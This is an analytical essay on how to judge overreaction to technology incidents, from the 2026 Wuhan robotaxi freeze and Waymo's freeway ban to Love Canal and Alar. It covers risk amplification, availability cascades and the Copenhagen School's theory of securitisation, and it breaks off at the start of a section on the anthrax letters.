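# Public overreaction after technology incidents and the securitisation of emerging technologies

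## How to tell an overreaction from a proportionate response

A technology incident is a publicly known accident, misuse or near miss involving a technology. Some incidents end with an inspection and a repair. After others, governments ban the technology, companies abandon it, or officials bring it under secrecy and emergency powers. In political science, securitisation is the process by which people come to accept an issue as an existential threat that justifies measures outside normal politics. People often complain that the public and governments respond to incidents more strongly than the danger warrants. This can be tested only with a definition of overreaction that doesn't depend on whether one likes the technology.

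A recent case shows the difficulty. On the evening of 31 March 2026, about a hundred driverless taxis from Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, stopped in traffic in Wuhan, in central China. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), traced the stoppage to a lost connection between the cars and the company's cloud servers. Each car then followed its "minimal risk" routine and halted where it was, in some cases on a ring road. Drivers behind ran into several of them. Some passengers were stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours until traffic police got them out, and the emergency button brought no useful help. Police reported no injuries, according to the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu.

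In April, The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* reported, citing unnamed sources, that China had stopped issuing new licences for autonomous cars nationwide. Companies could not add cars, start a test project or enter another city. Baidu's Wuhan service shut down altogether, and a hundred days later most of its cars were still under covers in remote car parks. In July, San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026) reported that the authorities were granting permission again, though AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review* reported a restart only in "some cities".

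China froze self-driving taxis nationwide for months although no injuries had been reported, which looks like a clear overreaction. Futurism's *China Presses Pause on Self-Driving Taxis Nationwide*, however, concluded that the United States had seen enough collisions and near misses to consider its own pause.

### Four things called "reaction"

People disagree about what counts as an overreaction partly because they use "reaction" to mean fear, private behaviour, law and regulation, or what firms do voluntarily. These can move in different directions after the same incident.

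Researchers usually measure fear with surveys, but public fear after an incident may have another cause. Wuhan residents had protested against the robotaxis two years before the breakdown because they feared for taxi drivers' jobs. The Straits Times reported that regulators froze approvals for several months from late 2024 to calm residents. Anyone who attributes the 2026 freeze to panic about safety has to account for the public's earlier hostility over jobs.

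Private behaviour means what people do with their own time and money, such as whether they ride, buy, sell or move away. Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) reported that Baidu's shares fell 3.9% on the freeze, while rival firms saw smaller declines. Passengers may be harder to put off, though the evidence here is a forecast and not a count of rides. Futurism cited a Morgan Stanley estimate that autonomous rides in the United States would grow from 15 million in 2025 to 36 million in 2026, despite a power cut in San Francisco late in 2025 that left robotaxis clogging the streets.

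Law and regulation are the responses a state can enforce. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the robotaxis of Waymo, a sister company of Google, from the state's freeways. Three Waymo cars had driven into a construction zone on 5 November, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. Waymo said the construction-zone encounters involved no injuries or collisions (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

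Some of the response to an incident comes from firms themselves. Waymo also stopped its freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's order had no force. The company, not the regulator, therefore made the decision in three of the five affected markets, although a firm may make such a decision because it expects a ban or a lawsuit. Similarly, in 2023 California suspended the permits of Cruise, the robotaxi unit of General Motors, after a collision that left a pedestrian seriously injured, and within days Cruise grounded its entire fleet (Hull and Welch, 2023). General Motors later left the robotaxi business, according to KQED's *After Losing Billions, GM Ends Effort to Develop Cruise Robotaxis*. The department also based the suspension on Cruise's failure, by the department's account, to disclose full details of the collision, as KQED reported at the time, so the severity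 of the injury is a poor measure of what the regulator was responding to.

### What the word "overreaction" means

The political scientist Moshe Maor, in *Understanding policy over- and underreactions in times of crisis* (2018), defines overreactions as policies that impose costs without producing offsetting benefits, and underreactions as policies that do some good, but less than another policy would have done. In his fuller definition of overreaction, the costs are social, and both costs and benefits may be "objective and/or perceived". *Strategic Policy Overreaction as a Risky Policy Investment* accordingly describes overreaction as "an objective fact and, at the same time, a matter of interpretation".

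The words "and/or perceived" can change whether a response counts as an overreaction. Suppose a licence freeze prevents no accident but leaves people willing to ride in robotaxis again. The freeze may have been worthwhile if public calm counts as a benefit, but it was a waste if only prevented harm counts. *Deliberate disproportionate policy response* (Maor, 2021) argues that a government may even choose a disproportionate policy deliberately, for political gain.

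Meyer (2016), in *Over- and under-reaction to transboundary threats*, is less willing to judge overreaction by perception alone. He accepts that it is useful to study how politicians and the press construct a fiasco, but also wants a sound assessment of the failure itself. He counts a response as an overreaction if the threat was illusory or exaggerated, or if officials could realistically have dealt with a genuine threat by significantly cheaper or less risky means. Simply comparing a response's costs with its benefits can miss the second case, since a ban may do more good than harm even when a repair would have been a better choice.

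Together, these accounts support two definitions. An overreaction is a response whose costs exceed its benefits, judged on what people could know when they chose it. An underreaction is a response that omits precautions whose expected benefits exceeded their costs. Meyer's point about cheaper means fits these definitions if one judges each part of a response separately. Where a repair would have removed nearly all the danger, the extra cost of a ban brought almost no extra benefit.

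### Three yardsticks

The obvious test is to compare a response's costs with its benefits. In April 2010 the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull spread ash across the flight paths of northern Europe, and aviation authorities led by Eurocontrol, the European air-traffic organisation, closed the airspace. They were following international guidance that aircraft should avoid ash at any concentration. Flights fell by more than 80% in three days. By Meyer's figures, the closure disrupted 10 million passengers' journeys and cost the industry over $1.7 billion. Five days after the eruption, the authorities changed how they measured the ash, divided the sky into three zones by concentration, and let flights gradually resume. Meyer classes the closure as an overreaction, and the speed of the change is good evidence for this because it suggests that a less costly rule was already available.

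However, the costs and benefits of a response are hard to compare. Airlines can count cancelled flights, but the number of crashes avoided has to be estimated by reasoning about what would have happened if the planes had flown. The costs are also uncertain. For the American "war on terror", Meyer cites one total of $1.6 trillion, which covers military operations narrowly, and another of $4.4 trillion for the wider economic cost. When the cost estimate alone can vary by a factor of nearly three, comparing it with the benefits will not settle many close cases.

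It is fairer to judge decision-makers by the evidence they had at the time. In the swine flu outbreak of 2009, the World Health Organization correctly judged the probable spread of the virus. According to Meyer, however, it did not recognise and announce early enough that the virus was no more lethal than normal flu, and many countries overreacted as a result. The date of each decision therefore matters, because heavy preparation is easier to defend when a virus's lethality is unknown than after reassuring data have come in.

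The weakness of this test is that somebody has to reconstruct what was knowable at the time, usually after an inquiry has opened and everyone knows the outcome. The test can also be too lenient, because a regulator who never gathers evidence can always claim there was none. Nor can officials just wait until they know more, because, as Meyer points out, time spent gathering information reduces their capacity to act early.

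The third test is whether similar risks are treated consistently, and it is the one that defenders of a technology tend to use. California does not ban all human drivers from freeways when a few of them mistakenly drive into roadworks. According to Auto Express' *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways*, Waymo claims 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than an average human driver, based on its own analysis of 220 million miles driven up to March 2026. If the claim holds, a freeway ban may push passengers into more dangerous cars.

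The comparison depends on what counts as "similar". A crash rate averaged over all of Waymo's driving is a poor guide to the risk in freeway construction zones, and the department's complaint was that the cars kept entering zones with workers in them; it cited similar incidents on 18 May. Driverless cars also share software, so many can make the same mistake at once, whereas human drivers mostly make mistakes one at a time. Three Waymos entered the same closed area, and a hundred Baidu cars stopped on the same evening. Finally, an inconsistency doesn't show which of the two treatments is wrong, and the law may be too easy on human drivers. Two academics quoted in WPXI's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) take roughly this view. Billy Riggs said autonomous vehicles remain safer than human drivers but still struggle with context, and Philip Koopman, a specialist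 in their safety, welcomed the ban as firmer action than before.

By these tests, the Wuhan freeze looks less excessive than it did at first. It held back the industry's growth, but Baidu's rivals Pony AI and WeRide kept carrying passengers in the cities they already served. Baidu had not publicly explained the failure when officials imposed the freeze, and officials had reason to wonder whether other companies' cars would also stop in moving traffic. A draft national standard completed in June requires a car to cope by itself when communications fail, which is the fault that stranded Baidu's passengers. The long closure of the Wuhan service is harder to judge without knowing when Baidu had a repair ready.

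### How far one accident should move an estimate

How much a single accident should change a reasonable person's mind depends on how much that person already knew, and standard probability theory describes this dependence exactly. Much of the case against strong reactions rests on the intuition that one accident is only one data point, which is sometimes right.

Experience with nuclear reactors can be measured in reactor-years (one reactor running for one year). Nobody knows the true accident rate, but a gamma distribution, a family of curves for quantities that cannot fall below zero, can describe the experts' uncertainty about it. Two numbers determine the curve, its shape *a* and a quantity *b* in reactor-years. The curve's average, *a*/*b*, serves as the experts' best estimate of the rate. One can think of *b* as the amount of experience behind the estimate and *a* as the number of accidents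 in that experience, though *a* needn't be a whole number.

If accidents occur independently and at a steady rate, one accident in *t* further reactor-years adds one to *a* and *t* to *b*. The best estimate then moves from *a*/*b* to (*a* + 1)/(*b* + *t*).

Suppose three groups of experts start with the same best estimate of one accident in 20,000 reactor-years, and an accident then happens within 400. The groups differ only in how much knowledge they based the estimate on.

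| Shape *a* | Experience *b* (reactor-years) | Estimate before | Estimate after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 16,700 | 1.2 times |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 6,900 | 2.9 times |
| 0.05 | 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 1,300 | 15 times |

The less experts knew before an accident, the stronger a reasonable reaction to it will be. Every row of the table has the same accident and the same expert estimate beforehand, yet the well-informed group should barely change its estimate, while the group with little evidence should multiply its estimate by fifteen.

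These inputs are illustrative and do not come from any reactor fleet, although they represent events like the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The model is also crude because it gives every reactor the same unchanging rate, when in practice engineers repair what failed and the rate should drop. But a citizen who cannot check the experts' 100,000 reactor-years of evidence, or who has caught them hiding things, may sensibly reason from the bottom row of the table while the experts reason from the top row. The public then reacts more strongly than the experts, although neither side has made an error of logic.

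New technologies mostly belong near the bottom of the table. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) lists scarce early information and the possibility of extreme outcomes among their distinctive features, and recommends rules that regulators revise in sequence as they learn. The gamma model supports this advice because its risk estimate rises after an accident and falls during accident-free operation. After the accident, the group in the bottom row should halve its new estimate if another 1,400 reactor-years pass without one. A sharp response to a first accident can therefore be right at the time but an overreaction ten years later if nobody has revisited it.

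### When a precaution pays

An estimate of danger, even a much higher one, is not enough to decide what to do. The decision also depends on the downsides of acting and the size of the possible loss.

Suppose a precaution costs 1, in whatever unit, and averts a loss of 20 if the danger turns out to be real. If the chance of the danger is *p*, the precaution saves 20*p* on average. It pays whenever 20*p* is more than 1, that is, whenever the danger is likelier than 5%. (This assumes that the precaution always works. One that works half the time pays only above 10%.)

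The rule explains why the rows of the table can justify different actions, not just different levels of worry. If everyone initially puts a danger at 1%, an accident that raises the estimate 1.2 or 2.9 times leaves it below the 5% threshold for acting, so a precaution would still be an overreaction. An accident that raises the estimate fifteenfold puts it well above the threshold, so a precaution would be justified.

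Suppose the probability of harm is 10%, twice the break-even level for the precaution. An official who guards against ten such dangers spends 10 and on average averts one loss of 20. The spending is worthwhile but hard to defend in public, because nine precautions in ten will look needless afterwards. Those nine warnings were false alarms in the strict sense, since the harm would not have occurred even if nobody had acted, but none of the nine precautions was an overreaction.

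Luck can also make a bad decision look good. If the danger is 2%, taking a precaution fifty times costs 50 and averts, on average, one loss of 20. Taking it is therefore an overreaction, even on the one occasion when disaster would have struck and the official seems to have foreseen it. Underreaction is even harder to detect. If the danger is 10%, someone who skips the precaution makes a mistake every time, but nine times in ten nothing happens to expose it.

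People struggle to separate how likely an event was from whether it happened. Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate, once the outcome is known, how likely and how knowable it was. After a disaster, it makes scattered hints look like a clear warning. Meyer gives the example of the Rwandan genocide, for which writers have cited a supposed abundance of good early warnings. On closer examination, many were vague, lacked credibility or were not warnings at all. After a year without a disaster, the same bias makes people remember a one-in-ten danger as something that was never going to happen.

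In the tenth case the danger was real, but if the precaution worked, nothing happened there either. This is the preparedness paradox, in which successful prevention makes the original warning look mistaken. An observer who sees only that ten precautions were paid for and no disasters followed cannot tell which precaution prevented one. That requires other evidence, such as a fault that engineers found and fixed before it could do damage, or what happened in a comparable place that faced the same danger and did not prepare.

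## Why a small accident can produce a large response

Even an accident that hurts nobody can change people's estimate of a danger. Risk researchers use the term "signal value" for what an incident seems to reveal about the chance of further and worse incidents. People judge signal value partly by their feelings, partly from the press and partly from each other, and politicians then respond to the public mood. The response can grow at any of these stages.

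### Dread and unfamiliarity

The American psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed research on how people judge hazards in *Perception of risk* (1987). He and his colleagues had asked people to rate dozens of activities and technologies on qualities such as newness and whether those exposed had any control. Two factors, dread and unfamiliarity, explained most of the variation in the ratings. Dread covers hazards that seem catastrophic, uncontrollable or unfairly distributed, and unfamiliarity covers those that are new, invisible or slow to show their harm. In one comparison, college students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, ranked nuclear power the riskiest of thirty items, while a group of experts ranked it twentieth. When researchers asked laypeople to estimate yearly fatalities, their answers roughly resembled the technical estimates, but their judgements of risk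 followed the other qualities.

An accident's signal value depends on the same qualities. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn, Slovic and colleagues, 1988) points out that a train wreck can kill many people but disturb few beyond the victims' families and friends, because the system is familiar. A minor mishap in a reactor or a genetics laboratory can alarm a whole country if people conclude that the operators don't understand or control what they are running. Reassurance can also send a bad signal. If regulators announce that a contaminant in the water supply poses very little risk compared with other things, residents may conclude that the regulators don't care who gets hurt.

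### When the worst case crowds out its probability

Signal value concerns probability, and a careful person could judge it correctly. But the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Probability Neglect* (2002) that strong emotion focuses people's attention on how bad an outcome would be and leaves little for how likely it is. Someone who can vividly picture a plane crash may pay almost as much to remove a tiny chance of one as to remove a much larger chance.

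Sunstein's claim about probability neglect is narrower than the name suggests. Sunstein, who drew partly on laboratory tests, accepts that large differences in probability change people's behaviour, but less than standard theory predicts. People also pay more attention to the odds when they can see the downside of ignoring them. He cites a study in which frequent flyers were less willing than others to accept airport delays for a small gain in safety.

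People also tend to sort risks into "safe" and "unsafe". An accident can move a hazard from "safe" to "unsafe", which sharply increases concern even if the probability has barely changed. One person may sensibly ignore a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, but a government whose 200 million citizens all face that risk should expect 400 deaths. Sorting risks this way can therefore lead to too much regulation of risks that people have noticed and too little of those they haven't.

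Slovic and Sunstein draw different conclusions from public fear. Slovic argues that laypeople's idea of risk is richer than experts' and includes legitimate concerns, such as fairness and consent, that a count of expected deaths leaves out. Sunstein agrees that ordinary people sometimes rationally care about values that experts disregard, but he denies that this excuses ignoring probability. Suppose a woman regards a death from radiation as five times as bad as a death on the road because nobody asked whether she wanted a reactor nearby. Her view could justify spending five times as much to prevent the radiation death, but not spending the same amount whether its probability is 1% or 99%.

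Sunstein's argument is stronger where people know the odds and believe them, which they often don't after an accident. He concedes in a footnote that people who cannot assign a probability might do well to focus on the worst case. Residents who seem to neglect probability may instead disbelieve the number announced by a local utility they distrust.

### How news of a risk grows or shrinks

Most people hear about the accidents that worry them from others, who have already selected and interpreted the news. Kasperson and colleagues borrowed the term "amplification" from communications theory to describe how a risk's perceived size and social effects grow or shrink as news of it passes through media, institutions and groups. They called this the social amplification of risk.

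The process starts with an accident, a leak or just the discovery of one. Information about the event reaches scientists, regulators, reporters, campaign groups, and people's friends and colleagues, all of which the paper calls amplification stations. People at each station use only part of the information they receive. They interpret it with rules of thumb, attach values to it, check their reading with their peers and decide what to do. They may then pass on a new version, which the next station changes again.

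Heavy coverage can increase alarm even when it is accurate, because it keeps attention on one danger and reminds people of earlier failures. Dramatic coverage can also increase alarm, such as a report during the Three Mile Island accident that a hydrogen bubble might blow the head off the reactor within two days. Open disputes among experts make people doubt that anyone understands the hazard. In *Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk* (1993), Sandman, Miller and colleagues gave people invented news stories that contained the same risk information. Readers rated the risk higher when the story described a public meeting full of distrust and controversy.

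Amplification can begin before any reporter hears of the danger. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was assessing ethylene dibromide, a chemical used to fumigate soil and grain. The public was already worried about food and groundwater, so the agency concentrated on exposure through those two, although it knew that emissions from leaded petrol were also a significant source. So from the start the public heard about cancer risks from food and water but not from the air.

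Once people have formed a view of the risk, they may stop buying a product, protest, sue or demand new rules. The effects of these actions, which Kasperson and colleagues call secondary impacts, can reach firms that had nothing to do with the event. When Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination, rival French cheesemakers at first celebrated, but worldwide consumption of the cheese then fell by more than 25%, regardless of who made it. China's 2026 licence freeze similarly stopped robotaxi companies from expanding even if their own cars had not broken down.

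A response to an accident can increase the physical danger. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although shutdown and restart are reportedly by far the riskiest phases of operation.

A 1989 follow-up, *Social amplification of risk*, looked for such patterns in 128 hazard events, mostly from the previous ten years. It compared physical consequences, media coverage and public perceptions with the social and economic impacts. It concluded that amplification substantially shaped the impacts and appeared to vary systematically with the characteristics of the hazard. Renn and colleagues added in *The social amplification of risk* (1992) that press coverage rose roughly in line with physical damage, and that the number of people exposed affected perceptions more than the number killed or injured did.

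The response is more orderly than the word "hysteria" suggests. An accident that exposes thousands of people is informative even if nobody dies. But the results are only correlations. Serious events attract both reporters and regulators, so the results cannot establish how much of the regulation the reporting caused.

The word "amplification" is also open to an objection: a stereo amplifies a signal that already has some strength, so an amplified risk seems to need a true risk to compare it with. Kasperson and colleagues deny that "true" and "distorted" risk exist separately. Yet they set out to explain why risks that experts assess as minor cause so much concern, and so they use the expert estimate as a baseline. The framework still works if one treats that estimate as a reference point that may be wrong. "Amplified" then means only that a response was large relative to the harm experts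 expected, whether or not it was excessive.

Some researchers also suggest that amplification can correct technical assessments, which leave out indirect harms such as lost trust and stricter regulation. Three Mile Island probably killed nobody through radiation, but it devastated the utility that owned the plant. This argument can become circular, because if the costs of the reaction count as part of the risk, every large reaction is evidence of a large risk and nobody can overreact. Those costs therefore have to count against the reaction.

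The same framework covers risks that the public plays down. The 1988 paper lists indoor radon, smoking, driving without a seat belt and aflatoxin (a carcinogen in peanut butter) as well-documented dangers in which the public took little interest. A theory that allows public concern to either grow or shrink can be tested only if it predicts which will happen. Dread and unfamiliarity help predict this, since smoking is familiar and people choose to do it. The paper describes the framework as only "fledgling" and leaves open whether it would ever predict particular controversies.

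### How one voice can tip a street

People also base their beliefs partly on what those around them seem to believe. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) combines this tendency with the availability heuristic, by which people judge an event to be more likely the more easily they can think of examples. In an availability cascade, a belief seems more plausible the more often people voice it, which leads more people to accept and repeat it.

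People join a cascade for informational reasons, when they lack information and assume that others know better, or for reputational reasons, when they want approval or fear censure. These reasons reinforce each other. For example, a man who doubts a chemical scare may keep quiet to avoid seeming callous, and his neighbour, who hears no doubts from anyone, may become sincerely alarmed.

One person can determine whether a whole group voices alarm, as in this example of a kind the sociologist Mark Granovetter analysed in 1978. Nine people live on a street near an old dump, and each will voice alarm once enough others have. The first needs to hear one other person, the second needs two, and so on up to the ninth, who needs nine. Nobody speaks, because each is waiting for someone else. Then a tenth person moves in who speaks without prompting. The first neighbour joins in, then the second, and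 soon all ten have voiced alarm.

Now suppose the most easily alarmed neighbour needs to hear two people complain before joining in, instead of one. The newcomer complains and nobody follows. An opinion poll taken beforehand would have shown almost no difference between the two streets, yet everyone on the first street becomes alarmed while the newcomer on the second complains alone. A single newspaper story would be enough to spread alarm through the second street as well, if the neighbours treated it as another person complaining.

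Kuran and Sunstein call people who deliberately try to start cascades "availability entrepreneurs". These people may be activists, or they may work for companies, newspapers or governments, and many believe what they are saying.

If everyone on the street joined for informational reasons, ten people hold a belief based on one person's evidence. If they joined for reputational reasons, a secret ballot would reveal the doubters. Either way, the number of alarmed people is a poor measure of how strong the evidence is. The newcomer may still be right. Kuran and Sunstein also find cascades in the struggle for black civil rights and in campaigns against smoking, and they note that the same process can spread complacency about a serious danger.

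### Love Canal and Alar

Their main case is Love Canal, an abandoned waterway at Niagara Falls, New York. Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company filled it with more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste, covered it with dirt and sold it to the local board of education for $1. A school and more than 200 houses were later built on or near the site. The canal overflowed in 1976 after several unusually wet years, and tests found low levels of carcinogens in nearby basements. The EPA reported that the levels were not threatening.

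In June 1978 Lois Gibbs, a housewife living near Love Canal, read frightening stories in the local newspaper and began going door to door with a petition. In August the state's health commissioner declared an emergency and sought to move pregnant women and children under two. Other residents then asked why their health mattered less, and the state soon agreed to relocate the 239 families closest to the canal. In May 1980 the press reported a leaked study that found chromosome abnormalities in 11 of 36 residents. The study had not yet gone through the EPA's peer review. That month a group of residents held two EPA officials hostage, and the next day President Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families. Later that year Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean up hazardous waste sites.

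Kuran and Sunstein treat the Love Canal episode as a costly mistake. Other scientists discredited the chromosome study, and later research by the state health department found no abnormal health trends among residents. In 1982 an EPA study based on 6,000 samples found "no evidence of environmental contamination", though it did report contamination immediately beside the canal. However, Kuran and Sunstein conclude only that a significant danger "remains unproven", not that there was none. In 2011 researchers who had traced former residents reported more premature births than expected among children born there before the evacuation, though the statistical evidence was weak.

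Moving the families closest to Love Canal in August 1978 was a defensible precaution, because officials knew that the dump was leaking and that there were carcinogens in nearby basements, but did not know how far the chemicals had spread. The 1980 relocation order covered homes farther away and followed an unreviewed study and a hostage-taking, so it looks much more like an overreaction. Whether Superfund was worthwhile depends on the many other sites it covers, not on Love Canal alone.

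The second case, from 1989, involves Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples to keep them on the tree longer. About 1% of it was UDMH, and preliminary tests had found more tumours in rodents exposed to high levels of UDMH. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, estimated from these results that one in 4,200 exposed preschool children would develop cancer. It set out to repeat its message in so many outlets that consumers could not avoid it. The television programme *60 Minutes* showed an apple overlaid with a skull and crossbones. Many schools removed apples from their lunchrooms, and one caller asked whether to pour apple juice down the drain or take it to a toxic waste dump. Apple growers in Washington State lost at least $125 million in six months, and the manufacturer stopped selling Alar in the United States.

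The EPA estimated the cancer risk from Alar at one in 111,000 and later at one in 250,000, about a sixtieth of the campaigners' figure. A United Nations panel considered even that too high. But David Rall and Philip Landrigan argued in *The Washington Post* in 1998 that the case against Alar rested on solid science. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a small risk. American regulators have often used a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million as a benchmark, and the EPA's lower figure is four times that. A risk of that size may justify withdrawing a spray with modest benefits, but it does not justify giving children less fruit.

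Kuran and Sunstein say their argument does not depend on the particular examples. That is a fair claim about the mechanism, but they picked these cases to illustrate it, so we cannot use the cases to estimate how often an alarm that spreads this way is false.

### What politicians do with alarm

The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1972 that public concern follows an "issue-attention cycle". At first a problem worries specialists but not the public. A dramatic event then alarms the public, who are confident that government can solve the problem. Later people realise what a solution would cost, their interest declines and another issue takes over. The programmes founded during the alarm usually outlast it. Love Canal fits this cycle only in part, because public concern lasted as well as Superfund, the programme it led to. In a 1987 EPA study, Americans still ranked hazardous waste sites first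 among environmental problems.

The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied why some disasters change policy and others don't. He used the term "focusing events" for sudden, uncommon events that cause harm or suggest greater harm to come, and that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time. These events give an opportunity to groups that already wanted change. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress passed an oil pollution law that had been stuck for more than a decade. Similarly, the EPA was already drafting a waste law before Love Canal became national news. A response can therefore seem too large for one accident because much of it deals with older problems. Where no organised group has a proposal ready, even a severe disaster may change little.

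Maor uses the term "policy bubble" for an overreaction that sustains itself over a long period. As with a rising share price, early support attracts more support, and the agencies and contractors who gain from a policy then defend it. Congress added $6.9 billion to Superfund in 1986 and $5.1 billion in 1990. That growth could be a sign of a bubble or of a sound programme expanding as more dangerous dumps were found, and only an estimate of the benefits could distinguish the two.

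Officials may also overreact deliberately, as Maor describes, without being frightened or misinformed. New York's governor, Hugh Carey, was in a close race for re-election when Love Canal residents screamed at him that he was killing their children. In 1980 Carter needed Carey's support for the Democratic nomination, and Carey obtained $15 million in federal assistance to help buy the residents' homes. Timing alone doesn't prove a motive, and a politician seeking votes may still do the right thing. The response to the 1996 crash of TWA Flight 800, which killed 230 people, is more suggestive of deliberate overreaction. Kuran and Sunstein see signs that officials publicly pretended to take rumours of terrorism seriously without believing them. New security measures followed within months, costing taxpayers an estimated $400 million a year. Investigators later attributed the crash to a fuel-tank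 explosion.

The break-even rule for precautions helps explain why politicians are tempted to overreact. The precaution in the earlier example is worthwhile for society when the danger is likelier than 5%. If a politician feels only a fifth of the cost, because taxpayers elsewhere bear most of it, but would take the blame for the whole loss, the precaution is worthwhile for that politician above 1%. Between 1% and 5%, the politician gains from a policy that is an overreaction for society, even if everybody reads the evidence calmly.

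The incentive can also favour inaction. When a precaution hurts an organised industry and the harm it would prevent is decades away, a politician may feel the whole cost of the precaution but only a fifth of the loss from the harm. The threshold for acting then rises to 25%, and the likely mistake is to do too little. During the alarm over Love Canal, American governments generously subsidised tobacco farmers and relied almost entirely on health warnings to deal with cigarettes, to which a later study attributed about 400,000 deaths a year.

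## How a technology becomes a security matter

The alarm over Love Canal led Congress to create an expensive programme, but it did so through an ordinary law, and the public could go on arguing about the programme. After other alarms, officials take a technology out of ordinary politics by making research secret, screening researchers, or putting soldiers or police in charge. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, sets out the standard account of how this happens. Scholars call the three and their colleagues the Copenhagen School because they belonged to that city's peace research institute.

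### A claim and an audience

Securitisation theory starts from the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea of a speech act, in which saying something is itself an action. A couple who say "I do" at a wedding become married by saying it. Similarly, a minister who calls a virus a threat to the nation's survival can change what the government is allowed to do about it, if the right people agree.

A securitising actor, usually someone with authority, claims that a technology threatens something the actor wants to protect, called the "referent object". This is often the state, but it can be an economy, a national identity or an ecosystem. An audience, which may be the public, a parliament or a small group of officials, then has to accept the claim. If it does, the actor can use extraordinary measures that the audience would reject in normal politics, such as secrecy, emergency powers, bans or military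 control.

The claim is only a securitising move until the audience accepts it, and many moves fail. The number of deaths is a poor predictor of which moves succeed. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) points out that traffic accidents kill far more people each year than terrorists do, yet governments have used terrorism, not traffic accidents, to justify mass surveillance and the suspension of civil rights.

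Buzan and his co-authors placed public issues on a scale with three categories. In the first, the state takes no interest in an issue. In the second, the issue is open to debate and ordinary policy. In the third, officials deal with it quickly and may break normal rules. Hansen and Nissenbaum (2009), in *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School*, objected that the state regulates almost everything, so the first category is nearly empty. They redefined it as issues that experts settle by technical consensus while politicians and the press pay little attention. The rules on aircraft and volcanic ash fitted that description until April 2010.

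The 1998 book gives three conditions that help a move succeed. The speaker should tell a recognisable security story, with a deadly threat, a point of no return and a way out. The speaker also needs authority with the audience. It also helps if people already see the threat as dangerous, as they do with tanks on a border.

A technology incident can supply that last condition. Cold War strategists who warned of nuclear war could point to Hiroshima, but Hansen and Nissenbaum note that people who warned of a computer catastrophe in the 1990s had no earlier one to cite. They invoked a military disaster instead, warning of an "electronic Pearl Harbor".

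Scholars disagree about how much has to change before a securitisation counts as successful. The political scientist Rita Floyd, in E-International Relations' *Interview*, calls a securitisation "rhetorical" when someone makes a threat claim and the audience consents to it. She calls it "full" only when the actor, or somebody under the actor's power, also behaves differently. Floyd had already noted in *Extraordinary or Ordinary Emergency Measures* (2015) that many policies made in the name of security are not exceptional, which is a difficulty for the original theory.

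### Computers, climate and all of humanity

In 1998 Buzan and his co-authors saw no need for a separate theory of computer security, because they thought hacking had no cascading effects on other security issues. Hansen and Nissenbaum argued that later events had made this view out of date. In 2007 attackers disrupted Estonian public and commercial websites after the government moved a Second World War memorial. Many people described the attacks as the first war in cyberspace, and a NATO-backed cyber defence centre opened in Estonia the next year.

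Hansen and Nissenbaum argue that security claims about computers often describe a chain of instant disasters, in which a damaged network brings down banks, power supplies and armed forces together. They call this hypersecuritisation. Buzan coined the word for exaggerated threats and excessive countermeasures, but Hansen and Nissenbaum dropped exaggeration from the definition because it assumes a "real" threat to compare with. Their definition identifies a style of warning, so it cannot be used to decide whether a particular warning is exaggerated.

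Officials and companies make a large cyber disaster more believable by connecting it to ordinary trouble such as computer viruses and card fraud. They also present computer security as a problem only experts can solve, which makes political choices look like neutral technical ones. Hansen and Nissenbaum call this technification. It probably applies well beyond computers, since most audiences cannot check a specialist's claim about a reactor or a pathogen.

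Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, distinguishes threats from risks. A threat is a direct cause of harm, such as a terrorist with a vial of plague, and the natural response is to stop that person. A risk lies in the conditions that make harm possible, such as hundreds of laboratories with poor locks. Corry calls treating an issue as a risk "riskification", which leads to long-term precautions with no obvious end. He considers riskification a distinct kind of politics with its own advantages and dangers, and uses the concept to question the view that climate change has become a security issue in the Copenhagen School's sense.

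The original theory dealt mostly with states and nations that see each other as threats. In *Macrosecuritization and security constellations* (2009), Buzan and Wæver turned to larger-scale claims, which they called macrosecuritisations. The widest of these present all of humanity as needing protection. Warnings about nuclear war and climate change do this, as do some about AI. Such claims can change how people see a particular place. Kristensen and Mortensgaard's *Exploring the scales of climate change macrosecuritization through the Greenland ice sheet* describes how the ice came to seem both endangered and a threat to distant coasts.

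Macrosecuritisation, which presents a technology as a threat to all of humanity, is hard to complete because no single body can accept that claim for everyone. Governments have to accept it on humanity's behalf, and each may find it easier to persuade its own citizens that the threat is a rival country.

### The anthrax letters

Shortly after the September 11 attacks in 2001, someone posted anthrax spores to American politicians and news organisations. Twenty-two people fell ill and five died.

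American officials had begun to treat dangerous microbes as a security matter six years earlier. Morse (2015), a scientist at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who had co-chaired the committee behind the first rules, describes the change in *Pathogen Security*. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, used a false letterhead to order three vials of plague bacteria. No law stopped a private citizen from owning them, and he eventually pleaded guilty to wire fraud. In 1996 Congress told the government to draw up a list of "select agents", meaning microbes and toxins that could pose a severe threat to public health. Laboratories that shipped or received these agents then had to register.

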